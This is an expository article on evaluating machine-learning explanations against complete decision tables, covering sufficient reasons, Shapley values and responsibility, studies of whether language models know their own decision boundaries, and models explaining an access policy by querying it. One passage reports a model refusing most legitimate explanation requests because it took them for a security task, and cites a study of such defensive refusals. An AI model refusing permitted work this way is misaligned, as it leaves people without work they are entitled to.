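Huang and Marques-Silva decide whether a feature is relevant from a table of sufficient sets like the one above. They compare each set that includes the feature with the same set without it. The feature is relevant if adding it ever makes an insufficient set sufficient. Ana's guarantor never does this, so it is irrelevant. Ben's guarantor is relevant because *x*₂ is insufficient alone but sufficient with *x*₃. Once the table of sufficient sets exists, the test takes 2^(*m* − 1) comparisons per feature.

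The contrastive explanations give the same answer. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that a feature appears in some sufficient reason exactly when it appears in some contrastive explanation. Necessary features are even easier to find, because changing any one of them alone could reverse the decision. An evaluator who checked only single changes would therefore find Ben's payslip but miss his job and guarantor.

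Relevance is defined for each decision separately, so the guarantor can be irrelevant for Ana and relevant for Ben under the same lending rule. To show that a classifier never uses a feature such as sex, an auditor must establish that the feature is irrelevant to every decision in the table. A feature is irrelevant to every decision exactly when no boundary pair differs in it.

### How far each value moves the average

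The Shapley value divides the gap between a decision and the average decision among the features. Let φ(*S*) be the average decision over the rows that match the input on *S*, counting a granted loan as 1 and a refusal as 0. These are the shares in the table of fixed features above. The Shapley value of feature *i*, out of *m* features, is

Sv(*i*) = Σ |*S*|! (*m* − |*S*| − 1)! / *m*! × [φ(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − φ(*S*)],

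where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The factorials count orders. If someone fixes the features one after another, in every possible order, the Shapley value is the average amount by which fixing feature *i* moves φ.

Three features have six possible orders. In two of them, Ana's guarantor comes first and raises the share of loans granted from 1/2 to 3/4. In one, only her missing payslip comes before the guarantor, which raises the share from 1/4 to 1/2. In the other three, the guarantor comes after her job and changes nothing, because the lender ignores an employed applicant's guarantor. The average change is (1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4) / 6 = 1/8.

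The same calculation gives −1/4 for Ana's job and −3/8 for her missing payslip. The three values add up to −1/2, which is the difference between her refusal (0) and the average decision (1/2).

So the guarantor has a positive Shapley value although it is irrelevant to Ana's refusal. Both results are correct because having a guarantor makes a loan more likely across all eight rows, but an employed applicant without a payslip gets the same answer either way.

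Ben's Shapley values are 0 for his job, 3/8 for his payslip and 1/8 for his guarantor. His job belongs to one of his sufficient reasons, but its value is zero because two effects cancel. Fixing his job raises the share from 3/4 to 1 when only the payslip is already fixed, and lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2 when only the guarantor is. It has no effect in the other four orders. Huang and Marques-Silva regard zero values for relevant features and non-zero values for irrelevant ones as flaws in using Shapley values for explanation. They found irrelevant features with non-zero values in nearly every function of four binary features.

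Computing a Shapley value from a table requires comparing averages for 2^(*m* − 1) sets of features, which again takes time polynomial in the size of the table. The averages above count every row equally. If nine in ten applicants were employed, with the other two features still evenly split and all three independent, the Shapley value of Ben's payslip would rise from 3/8 to 19/40 and that of his guarantor would fall from 1/8 to 1/40. The lender's rule and every sufficient reason would stay the same.

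Shapley values can also divide quantities other than the average decision. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) replaces φ(*S*) with a function that is 1 if *S* is sufficient for the decision and 0 if it is not. Ana's values become 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and Ben's become 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. With this function, a feature gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Both versions are Shapley values, so anyone writing an answer key has to state which function the values divide.

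### How critical each value was

The degree of responsibility comes from the study of causation. Chockler and Halpern introduce it in *Responsibility and Blame* with the example of an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, any one of the six supporters could have changed the result, so each has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before one more vote could change the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

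Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, apply this to classifiers with binary features. To find a feature's responsibility, they look for a witness, which is a set of other features that meets two conditions:

- changing some or all of the features in the witness leaves the decision as it is;
- changing all of them together with the feature in question reverses it.

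If the smallest witness has *k* features, the degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1). If no witness exists, it is 0.

Ana's job and missing payslip each have a responsibility of 1, because changing either one alone reverses her refusal, so the witness is empty. Her guarantor has a responsibility of 0. Changing it alone does not reverse the refusal, and any witness would have to contain *x*₁ or *x*₂, but changing either of those reverses the refusal even if the guarantor stays the same.

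Ben's payslip has a responsibility of 1. He would still get the loan if he lost only his job, because he has a guarantor, or only his guarantor, because he has a job and a payslip. He would not get it if he lost both. His job and his guarantor are therefore witnesses for each other, and each has a responsibility of 1/2. His job has a Shapley value of 0, but it is half as responsible as his payslip.

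Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues chose this measure partly because of such backups. They argue that both inputs matter in the formula "true or true", although testing single changes would make both look unimportant, because changing either input alone leaves the value true.

For binary features, a feature together with its smallest witness is always a contrastive explanation. The feature's responsibility is therefore 1 divided by the size of the smallest contrastive explanation that contains it, and only relevant features have nonzero responsibility. A program that has already listed the contrastive explanations can compute the responsibilities from their sizes. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues compute responsibilities without such a list, in linear time for formulas in which each variable occurs once. The lending rule uses *x*₁ twice, so it requires their general method, an exhaustive search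 that takes exponential time in the number of features. On a complete table, the search covers at most 2^(*m* − 1) possible witnesses per feature.

The measure depends only on the smallest set, so it discards some information. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives a case with three players in which players 1 and 3 can change the outcome together, and so can players 2 and 3. All three players have a degree of 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both pairs.

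Cuartas Granada and colleagues instead score a feature by the share of all minimal sufficient reasons that contain it. For Ana and Ben, this score happens to equal the degree of responsibility, but the two can differ. For example, when three people all vote yes and the majority decides, any two of the votes form a minimal sufficient reason. Each vote is in two of the three reasons, so it scores 2/3, while its degree of responsibility is 1/2.

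### One table, several answer keys

Here are the answers for both applicants. Where a cell gives three numbers, they refer to job, payslip and guarantor in that order.

| Reference explanation | Question it answers | Ana (101, refused) | Ben (111, granted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal counterfactual | What is the closest case with a different decision? | 001 or 111 | 101 |
| Minimal sufficient reason | Which values guarantee this decision? | {*x*₁, *x*₂} | {*x*₁, *x*₂} or {*x*₂, *x*₃} |
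| Contrastive explanation | Which features could reverse it if they changed? | {*x*₁} or {*x*₂} | {*x*₂} or {*x*₁, *x*₃} |
| Relevant features | Which features belong to any such reason? | *x*₁, *x*₂ | *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ |
| Shapley values | How far does each value move the average decision? | −1/4, −3/8, +1/8 | 0, +3/8, +1/8 |
| Degree of responsibility | How close was each value to being decisive? | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1, 1/2 |

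Each definition suits a different purpose. A refused applicant who wants to know what to change needs a counterfactual, preferably one found using a distance measure that reflects how hard each change would be for her. If she wants to see all her options, she needs the full list of contrastive explanations. *Procedure without Judgment* deals with audit logs, which should name only the facts that forced a decision. A minimal sufficient reason does that. Someone who suspects that a forbidden feature played a part in a decision should ask whether that feature was relevant.

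Shapley values suit a reader who wants to know why a case differs from the average, because they divide the whole difference among the case's features. Responsibility measures how critical each feature was, and it gives a feature some credit even when other features would have produced the same decision without it. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, adds that this measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

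Suppose an explainer reports that Ben's job contributed nothing to his loan. This report is exactly right when scored against the Shapley values but wrong when scored against relevance or responsibility. More queries could not resolve the disagreement, because the evaluator already has every decision the classifier can make. Once the question is defined, the correct answer can be computed from the table, but the evaluator has to choose the definition before scoring anything and should base that choice on what the reader is supposed to learn from the explanation.

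Even after choosing a definition, the evaluator must decide which rows to count. Two of the eight rows describe people with a payslip but no job, which may be impossible. *Hard to Explain* (2024) defines versions of these explanations that consider only plausible inputs. If the evaluator drops those two rows, everyone with a payslip gets the loan, and Ben's only minimal sufficient reason is his payslip. His job and guarantor, which were relevant in the full table, become irrelevant, although the lender's decisions in the remaining rows are the same.

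## Do language models know where their own decision boundaries lie?

A language model asked what would have changed its decision will reply with a counterfactual, which may be invalid, or valid but much further from the original input than necessary. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, found that models' predictions often disagree with their own counterfactuals. But nobody can list every possible edit to open-ended text, so nobody can tell which valid edit is smallest. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by using complete tables, which let them check seven language models for both faults.

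### Three tables and two requests

The tables are simplified versions of well-known data sets.

| Task | Features, with the number of values | Rows | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | age (80), education (24) | 80 × 24 = 1,920 | above or below $50,000 a year |
| House prices | bedrooms (5), bathrooms (4), floors (4), area (20) | 5 × 4 × 4 × 20 = 1,600 | above or below $1,500,000 |
| Heart disease | age (11), sex (2), systolic blood pressure (8), cholesterol (11) | 11 × 2 × 8 × 11 = 1,936 | heart disease or not |

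Four of the seven models answer immediately: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning mode off. The other three are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer: OpenAI's o3 and two versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 32 and 70 billion parameters.

Once a model has decided every row, the researchers return to each conversation and ask the model to revise the input so that it would have given the other answer. They then look up the revised input in the complete table of the model's decisions.

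They worded the request in two ways. In the unconstrained version, they asked only for a revision that would have changed the model's answer. In the minimal version, they asked for the smallest such revision, one that falls "just the other side of your internal decision boundary", and explained how to measure size. They put each version in its own continuation of the conversation, so a model's answer to one was never in its context when it responded to the other. Both versions listed the allowed values of every feature, which kept the revised inputs inside the table.

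With 5,456 rows, seven models and two versions, this makes 76,384 requests for a counterfactual.

### Measuring the size of a change

The measure that Mayne and colleagues use, which averages the distances for each feature, is called Gower's distance, after John Gower, who published the general form in 1971. For inputs with *p* features, all of them numerical, ordinal or binary, it is

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = (1/*p*) Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / (maxₖ − minₖ),

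where the sum runs over the features and maxₖ and minₖ are the largest and smallest values of feature *k*. Ordinal values such as education levels count by their rank. The distance is 0 for identical inputs and 1 for inputs at opposite ends of every feature.

In the house table, the number of bedrooms runs from 1 to 5, a range of 4, so adding one bedroom moves a house by 1/4 of that range. Averaged over four features, this is a change of 0.0625. An extra bathroom or floor is a change of 0.083, because each of those features has a range of only 3. Area runs from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so an extra 500 square feet is a change of 500/9,500 ÷ 4, or about 0.013. By this measure, one bedroom is as big a change as 2,375 square feet.

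Suppose a model is asked about a house with 3,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors. Its table has "below" for a house with these rooms and floors at every size up to 4,000 square feet, and "above" from 4,500. The minimal counterfactual is the same house with 4,500 square feet, at a distance of 0.039. No closer house changes the decision, because any change to the rooms or floors adds at least 0.0625 to the distance.

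If the model instead proposes the largest house on the list, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the counterfactual is valid but its distance is 0.643, so its excess distance is 0.643 − 0.039 = 0.604. If the model proposes 3,500 square feet, the change is tiny, but the table still lists that house as "below", so the counterfactual is invalid.

Mayne and colleagues report two scores for each table besides the mean excess distance of the valid counterfactuals. Validity is the number of valid counterfactuals divided by the number of rows, and exact match is the number of minimal ones divided by the number of rows. Exact match cannot be higher than validity, because only a valid counterfactual can be minimal.

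### Too far or not far enough

Each cell below gives the results for income, house prices and heart disease, in that order. Validity and exact match are percentages.

| Model | Unconstrained: validity | Unconstrained: excess distance | Minimal: validity | Minimal: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99, 100, 100 | 0.15, 0.32, 0.19 | 50, 15, 32 | 31.5, 9.9, 15.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100, 100, 100 | 0.14, 0.41, 0.30 | 15, 10, 25 | 8.8, 7.3, 10.9 |
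| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89, 92, 94 | 0.11, 0.35, 0.41 | 11, 13, 34 | 3.9, 11.6, 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93, 78, 91 | 0.06, 0.30, 0.30 | 10, 21, 25 | 4.2, 13.2, 17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100, 100, 100 | 0.11, 0.37, 0.47 | 67, 18, 23 | 20.7, 9.5, 9.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99, 100, 100 | 0.15, 0.38, 0.34 | 52, 19, 19 | 31.1, 11.2, 10.3 |
| o3 | 100, 100, 100 | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 50, 40, 32 | 26.2, 23.9, 17.5 |

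Without an instruction to keep the change small, the models nearly always changed their decision but overshot the boundary by a wide margin. The counterfactuals from o3 were valid for every row of all three tables, but on average they lay 0.16, 0.42 and 0.50 further away than necessary. In the heart-disease table, the overshoot was therefore half the greatest possible distance between two patients. Exact match averaged 2.89% over all models and tables. It was at most 0.42% for house prices and heart disease, and almost all the exact matches were in the income table, which has only two features.

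Many of these counterfactuals were extreme cases. When o3 had to change the decision for a house from "below" to "above", it proposed the largest house on the list 46% of the time. In the heart-disease table, 34% of its counterfactuals were the highest or lowest point. Income has no such obvious extreme, because people do not simply earn more as they get older. For income, Llama 3.3 70B often proposed someone between 30 and 50 with a bachelor's degree, whoever the original person was.

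High validity is weak evidence of self-knowledge when a model answers like this. Anyone who knows that large houses cost more could guess that a model would price a mansion above $1,500,000. The counterfactual is true, but it gives the owner of a 3,000-square-foot house almost no information about where the model's threshold lies. Such answers do satisfy the unconstrained request, which doesn't mention the size of the change, and they show what users are likely to get if they don't ask for a small change.

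When models were asked for minimal counterfactuals, most of the ones they gave were invalid. Average validity fell from 97.14% to 36.30% for income, and from 96% to 20% and 98% to 27% for the other two tables. The valid counterfactuals were very close to minimal, with excess distances of about 0.02, 0.01 and 0.02 for o3. Exact match rose to an average of 14.9%, but no model exceeded 32% on any table.

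Overall, about 28% of the small edits were valid and 15% were exactly minimal, so more than half of the edits that crossed the boundary landed on the nearest possible point. Mayne and colleagues have a simpler explanation for this than precision. A model that always makes a tiny change will cross the boundary only if the original input was already next to it, and such a crossing is almost certain to be short.

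More capable models were not clearly better. Under the minimal request, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest validity for income and o3 had the highest for house prices, while the two DeepSeek reasoning models did worst on income. By contrast, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found that validity rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Its models started at about one billion parameters, whereas the smallest model of known size in the complete-table test had 27 billion. Under the unconstrained request, models of that size already had validity close to 100%, which leaves little room for it to rise with size.

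### Could something else explain the failures?

Low scores might come from the test's setup, so Mayne and colleagues varied the distance, the wording and the randomness of the models' output. They then tested three abilities that the task requires.

The same counterfactuals might look better under a different measure of distance, so the researchers tried three alternatives with Llama 3.3 70B. Two add up the differences between features after adjusting for how widely each feature varies. The third compares the meaning of the two descriptions, using a separate model to turn the text into numbers. Under every measure, the unconstrained counterfactuals were all valid but distant, and only 12% to 15% of the minimal ones were valid.

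It is unclear which table this check used. The paper says house prices, but the results for Gower's distance are identical to those it reports elsewhere for Llama 3.3 70B on income and do not match its house-price results. The version Mayne and colleagues published in conference proceedings has the same mismatch. The mismatch does not affect the main results, but this check cannot serve as evidence about house prices.

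The researchers had o3 write 20 versions of each request and tested them on Llama 3.3 70B with the house table. The scores barely changed, and no version produced counterfactuals that were both valid and minimal. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, changed some individual scores but not the overall pattern. For example, Gemma's validity for income under the minimal request fell from 50% to 37%, while Claude's for house prices rose from 18% to 25%.

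If small changes to the question moved a model's boundary, the boundary would have no definite location. To test this, the researchers had o3 paraphrase the income question in 50 ways and built a new table of Llama 3.3 70B's decisions for each paraphrase. They also raised the temperature to encourage variation. The decisions were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the invalid counterfactuals remained invalid in all 50 tables.

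The other 8.6% would have been valid under at least one wording. Llama's original validity here was 15.2%, and counting every counterfactual that was valid under any of the 50 tables would raise it only to about 22.5%. An unstable boundary therefore explains few of Llama's failures on income. Nobody ran this check on the other six models or the other two tables.

**Arithmetic.** To choose the smallest change, a model must be able to compare the sizes of changes. The researchers asked each model 1,000 questions about which of four alternatives was closest to a given house by Gower's distance. Guessing would score 25%. The four models that answer immediately scored between 58% and 72%, and the three reasoning models scored between 98% and 100%.

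Poor arithmetic may have held back the first group, but it can't explain the second group's results. DeepSeek-R1 32B got 98.65% of the quiz questions right, yet only 13% of its minimal counterfactuals for houses were valid. Gemma had the lowest quiz score but the highest exact match for income. A miscalculated distance can also make a counterfactual larger than necessary, but whether the counterfactual changes the decision is a separate question.

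A model also has to predict what it would decide about the revised input. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's chains of reasoning about houses and found no explicit attempt to do this. In one, the model has valued a house with 8,000 square feet, one bedroom, four bathrooms and three floors at more than $1,500,000. It reasons that larger homes tend to be more expensive, rejects 500 square feet as possibly too extreme and chooses 2,000 as more reasonable, without explicitly predicting its own answer for the smaller house.

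The researchers then wrote a prompt that told the model to propose a revised house, imagine seeing it in a new conversation and predict its own decision. If it predicted a different decision from the original, it had to try a house closer to the original one. Otherwise, it had to try one further away. After trying at least five candidates, it had to choose the closest one that it expected to change its decision.

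This procedure would lead towards the boundary if the predictions were right. With it, validity on the house table rose only from 21.44% to 23.34%, and excess distance increased from 0.025 to 0.033. The model now made predictions about itself, but Mayne and colleagues observed that these were often wrong.

One of the printed chains of reasoning shows how little basis the predictions had. The original house has 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and three floors. The model calculates that removing 500 square feet is the smallest possible change. It omits the division by four when averaging, but that doesn't affect which change is smallest. It then predicts that the price would fall below $1,500,000 at 9,500 square feet, giving as its reasons that area matters a lot and that the reduction might be enough.

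### Missing knowledge or a misread question?

The paper's title claims that language models don't know their own decision boundaries, but the models may have misunderstood the task. The DeepSeek model wrote as if the question were about the housing market or some other system's threshold. A model that never tries to predict its own decisions may still be able to, and the test would not detect that ability.

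Misunderstanding is probably not the whole explanation, because it should have little effect in this test. The first question about each house was whether it would cost more than $1,500,000. A model that interprets the second request as being about the market would estimate whether the revised house passes the same threshold. If its price estimates were consistent, the revised house would still fall on the correct side of its boundary. The low validity suggests that a model's estimates while searching for a small edit differ from those it makes when it sees the edited house afresh.

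The self-prediction prompt also removed much of the ambiguity but helped little. However, that experiment tested only one model on one table, and the model still mostly reasoned about houses in general. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether language models are incapable of accurate self-prediction or just had not learned it.

The test was especially demanding for the four models that answer immediately, because they had to return only the revised values and had no room to compare candidates. Their failures show that they could not produce the right answer at once, but they might have been able to work it out in writing. The reasoning models could work through the problem before answering, and they did no better overall.

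The claim also depends on how precisely a model must locate its boundary to count as knowing it. Suppose a model's estimate of its boundary is fairly accurate, with errors equally likely in either direction, and the model follows the instruction to aim just beyond the boundary. About half of its counterfactuals would fall short and count as invalid. A validity of 50%, which Gemma, GPT-4.1 and o3 reached on income, is therefore compatible with good approximate knowledge of the boundary. Results such as Llama's 10% on house prices are not, unless the model nearly always underestimated the distance to the boundary.

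Mean excess distance cannot settle this, because it leaves out the invalid counterfactuals. These count only as failures, whether they miss the boundary by a single step or by half the table. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge this gap. An evaluator could fill it by using the complete tables to measure how far each invalid counterfactual lies from the nearest input with the required decision. The paper's maps of the income table suggest that these distances would vary by model. More of o3's counterfactuals lie near the boundary than Llama's do, although many still fall short.

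The evidence supports a narrower claim than the title. The models could reliably produce inputs on the other side of their decision boundaries, so they had some information about which way to change an input, but they could not determine how far to change it. Mayne and colleagues show why this matters with their example of the clinician and the heart-disease patient. The clinician might respond to the model's counterfactual by prescribing a drug to lower the patient's blood pressure slightly. If the counterfactual is invalid, the model's prediction will be the same after the treatment, and a correct explanation might have led the clinician to a different treatment.

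### Newer models

All seven models date from early 2025 or before, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on newer models with the same three tables. The closest substitute is the benchmark in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), which covers 18 models. It has nine kinds of question about a model's own behaviour, such as whether a given edit to a prompt would change its answer. One kind adapts the counterfactual test by having the model write an edit that would change its own response. The evaluators run the model on the edited prompt to see whether the edit works, but without a complete table they cannot find the smallest edit that would.

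Two of the newer models wrongly predicted how they would respond to a false note in a simple arithmetic problem. In the problem, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so together they weigh 623 pounds. Zeng and colleagues added a note that Alex's recorded weight is 497 pounds, one less than the correct figure. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed its answer to 622 in nine of ten attempts, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. When asked whether the note would change their answers, both models answered no, because they would rely on the arithmetic. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made the same prediction but changed its answer in only three of ten attempts.

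High accuracy on such questions can be misleading. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, the model can score 95% by always predicting no change. On most tasks, Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of the best constant guess. The highest average after this subtraction was 0.147, for DeepSeek-V3.1. Their description of this as far from the maximum of 1 exaggerates the gap, because where a constant guess scores 0.8, even a perfect model can gain only 0.2. The models still had clear room to improve, and the rankings on individual tasks did not simply follow general capability, which agrees with the results from the complete tables.

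### Training models to predict themselves

Mayne and colleagues suspect that models lack this ability because nothing in their training rewards knowing what they would answer in another conversation. Models learn to predict text about the outside world and to give answers that people or automatic graders approve of. In a later summary of the paper, Mayne and colleagues are less sure that this holds for models trained on long tasks, where knowing its own strengths may help a model choose a strategy. They still expect a solution to need new training objectives.

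Several groups have since tried such objectives. Zeng and colleagues collected edits to prompts from about 100 data sets, ran a model with and without each edit, and used the outcomes as the correct answers to questions about that model. They then rewarded the model for answering correctly. This raised the average score of three open models, with some improvement on kinds of question left out of training.

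In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether an edit to a conversation would change their own behaviour. The training questions came from unexpected behaviour in realistic conversations. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The trained models also became better at predicting the effects of edits to conversations from a different source and, in a separate task, whether removing a hint would change their answer.

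A model's predictions could improve without self-knowledge if it learned how language models in general respond to edits. Zeng and colleagues tested this by having models predict each other's behaviour. They found no consistent advantage for a model predicting itself, and a stronger model could predict a weaker one better than the weaker one predicted itself. However, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found a small advantage for self-explanations over explanations by other models, in models with no special training.

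*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that training can connect a model's explanations to its own decisions. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to report how its answer would change if part of the prompt were removed. They took the correct reports from the model's behaviour before training, and used a penalty to discourage that behaviour from changing. It changed slightly anyway, so on some prompts those reports were no longer true of the model.

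On those prompts, the trained model's explanations matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour. They matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for moral judgements of people's stories and 63% for refusals of requests. If the model had only memorised its training answers, its explanations would have matched the old behaviour more often, as they did when Guo and colleagues left out the penalty.

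To someone relying on a counterfactual, whether it is correct matters more than where it came from. A complete table would score it the same way whether the model used self-knowledge or general knowledge about language models. However, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that training a model to predict its own behaviour also changes that behaviour, so comparing its predictions with the original answers overstates what it knows about itself. An evaluator who repeated the house-price test on a model trained this way would have to query all 1,600 rows again before scoring any counterfactuals.

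Some people were relieved by the original results, because they would rather not train models towards self-awareness. Mayne and colleagues answer that knowing its own decision boundaries seems different from a model recognising, for instance, that it has been deployed. They plan to check whether training models to know their decision boundaries also makes them better at recognising deployment.

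## Can a language model find the exact reason for a decision by querying the system that made it?

Mayne and colleagues asked language models to explain their own decisions, and the models could not test an answer before giving it. In *Procedure without Judgment*, Arunkumar V and four colleagues instead ask a model to explain the decisions of an access policy. The model never sees the policy's rules, but it can query the policy before answering. Its score therefore reflects how well it can experiment on an unfamiliar system and interpret the results, not how well it understands itself.

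### One request, one decision and 30 turns

The policy controls which actions an AI agent may take with its tools, such as sending emails or transferring money. Each request has ten categorical features, including the tool, the destination of the data, whether the data contain login credentials, and the user's role. Combining the values of these features gives 124,416 possible requests. The policy checks a short list of blocking rules in order and allows any request that matches none of them. It blocks 54.6% of the possible requests.

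The researchers can run the policy on every request, so they can list every minimal sufficient reason for every decision. One matching rule is enough to block a request, so the reasons for a block contain two or three features. An allowed request has to avoid every blocking rule, and its reasons contain three to six features.

In one test case, an agent tries to email login credentials to a public website. The data also include personal information, the session has no authorization, the stated intent is destructive, and there have been two earlier violations. The only minimal sufficient reason for blocking the request is the combination of the tool, the destination and the credentials. The other details look suspicious but are not part of that reason. Most blocked requests contain at least two such distractors.

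The model sees the request, the decision and the possible values of each feature. It has 30 turns, and on each turn it can do one of three things:

- query the policy on an altered version of the request;
- name a set of features and ask whether their values are sufficient for the decision;
- commit to a final answer.

Testing a set of features gives much more information than querying one altered request. With the tool, destination and credentials fixed, the other seven features have 1,296 combinations of values, and a single test covers all of them. A model querying altered requests could show that a set is insufficient by finding one different decision, but it could not prove in 30 queries that these three features are sufficient. Outside an experiment, someone with the complete table or the policy's code would have to provide the sufficiency test.

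### The scores, the ceiling and the floor

The researchers score each answer in four ways. An answer is exact if it is one of the minimal sufficient reasons, and sufficient if the values it cites guarantee the decision. Its precision is the share of cited features that are relevant to the decision. Its surplus is the number of cited features minus the number in the smallest reason. A negative surplus means the answer is too short to be sufficient.

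An answer can do well on the other scores without being exact. Ben, the loan applicant from the eight-row example, had two minimal sufficient reasons: his job and payslip, or his payslip and guarantor. An explanation that cites all three features is sufficient and has perfect precision, but its surplus is 1 and it isn't minimal.

The exact score accepts any one of the minimal reasons, which suits an audit log but serves a person who wants the decision reversed less well. Arunkumar V examined denials with several reasons in seven rule systems from access control and public benefits. In six of the systems, at least 95% of these denials could not be reversed by changing only the features in a single reason.

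The deletion algorithm, which serves as the upper benchmark, always finds an exact reason, using ten tests here. That reason is not always the smallest one, so the algorithm's average surplus is 0.27.

The baseline for judging a model's score is a method called single-flip, which tries every possible change to each feature on its own, ignoring combinations, and cites the features that can reverse the decision. With these ten features, that takes 28 queries. Single-flip finds the necessary features, those that belong to every minimal reason, so it gives the exact reason only when a request has just one minimal reason. That was true of 33 of the 64 requests in the main comparison, so single-flip scores 52%.

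### How well untrained models did

The researchers tested Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and three of Anthropic's Claude models, all with reasoning switched off. Opus 5 answered only 21 of the 120 requests, so its row can't be compared with the others.

| Model | Requests | Exact | Sufficient | Precision | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 120 | 16% | 94% | 69% | +1.98 |
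| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 120 | 58% | 75% | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 120 | 50% | 53% | 53% | −1.55 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21 | 100% | 100% | 100% | +0.10 |

Flash-Lite's results show why sufficiency alone is a poor score. Nearly all its answers guaranteed the decision, but on average they cited about two more features than the smallest reason contained. Ranking the models by sufficiency alone would have put Flash-Lite above Haiku and Sonnet.

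The researchers corrected much of this by adding one instruction, which told the models that a sufficient set was not yet the answer and that they should keep removing features as long as the set stayed sufficient. Flash-Lite's exact score rose from 16% to 43% and Haiku's from 58% to 75%. Both models already had the tool they needed, so they had originally failed partly because they stopped too early.

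Sonnet's score rose only from 50% to 51%, and most of its failures were formatting errors rather than poor choices of features. The program running the test required each action in a fixed format. On 55 of the 120 requests, Sonnet twice wrote out its reasoning in prose instead, and the program ended the attempt with an empty answer. In the case of the emailed credentials, Sonnet tested the credentials and destination together, then added the personal information. Neither set was sufficient, because both lacked the tool, and the attempt ended with an empty answer.

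Sonnet committed to an answer on 65 requests and was exact on 92% of them, close to Haiku's 95% on the same requests. These requests were easier, though, because Sonnet's format failures included 17 of the 18 requests in the sample whose smallest reason contained four features. With a program that had less strict format rules, Sonnet's overall score could have been between 50% and 96%.

Opus 5 refused most of the requests because it took them for a security task. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) documents this problem in legitimate defensive work, where models refused prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as neutral ones. The 21 requests that Opus answered were easier than average, and none needed a reason with more than three features. Haiku and Sonnet each scored 76% on them, compared with 58% and 50% overall. Opus did better than both on these requests,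 but this doesn't show how it would handle the hard ones.

These scores probably understate what current models can do. Anthropic has since replaced all three Claude models, and *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports 70.6% on a test of multi-step coding work where Sonnet 5 scored 10.3%. Nobody could repeat the test behind these scores under the same conditions with the new Haiku, because users cannot switch off its reasoning (Willison, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, 2026). Reasoning helped a lot in a related test by Arunkumar V, in which models saw the rules and explained denials. In four open models, it raised the share of explanations that cited enough to make a reversal possible from 40–77% to 89–99%.

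### Why the grader matters

Other experiments have let language models query an unknown system, but with a less certain way to check their answers. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) asked models to work out a whole hidden program, formal language or equation. Models did better when they could choose their own queries than when they only received random examples. For programs and languages, another language model graded the answers from 0 to 10, so a low grade could mean that the answer was wrong or that the grader misjudged it.

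That second possibility doesn't arise with the access policy. Every answer had a definite status, so the researchers could separate Flash-Lite's padding from Sonnet's format failures. Some uncertainty remains about the test itself, such as whether its format rule was too strict, but there is no uncertainty about whether a given set of features is a minimal sufficient reason.

Besides a complete table of decisions, exact answers about another system can come from software that computes exact probabilities for every state of a small simulated world, such as a slippery grid with holes in it. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, used such software to test language models on questions like which action is best in a given state, or whether the goal is still reachable. Across seven such worlds, a reasoning model passed 85% of the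 tests, a mid-sized model passed 70%, and a model with one billion parameters did worse than guessing. The tests cover the facts from which an explanation would be built, so passing them is necessary but not sufficient for explaining a decision correctly.

### Teaching a small model the procedure

The deletion algorithm solves the task perfectly, so the researchers tried to teach it to Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. They fine-tuned copies of the model on written records of solved cases. Some records came from the deletion algorithm, which tests each feature once. Others came from Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and the researchers kept only those that ended in an exact answer, so all the training examples were correct.

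The next table compares the results on 64 requests. Every language model received the instruction to keep removing features.

| Explainer | Exact | Sufficient | Surplus | Altered requests queried | Sets tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0% | 25% | +2.42 | 0 | 21.8 |
| Trained on 148 Opus and Sonnet records | 53% | 78% | +1.17 | 3.5 | 25.5 |
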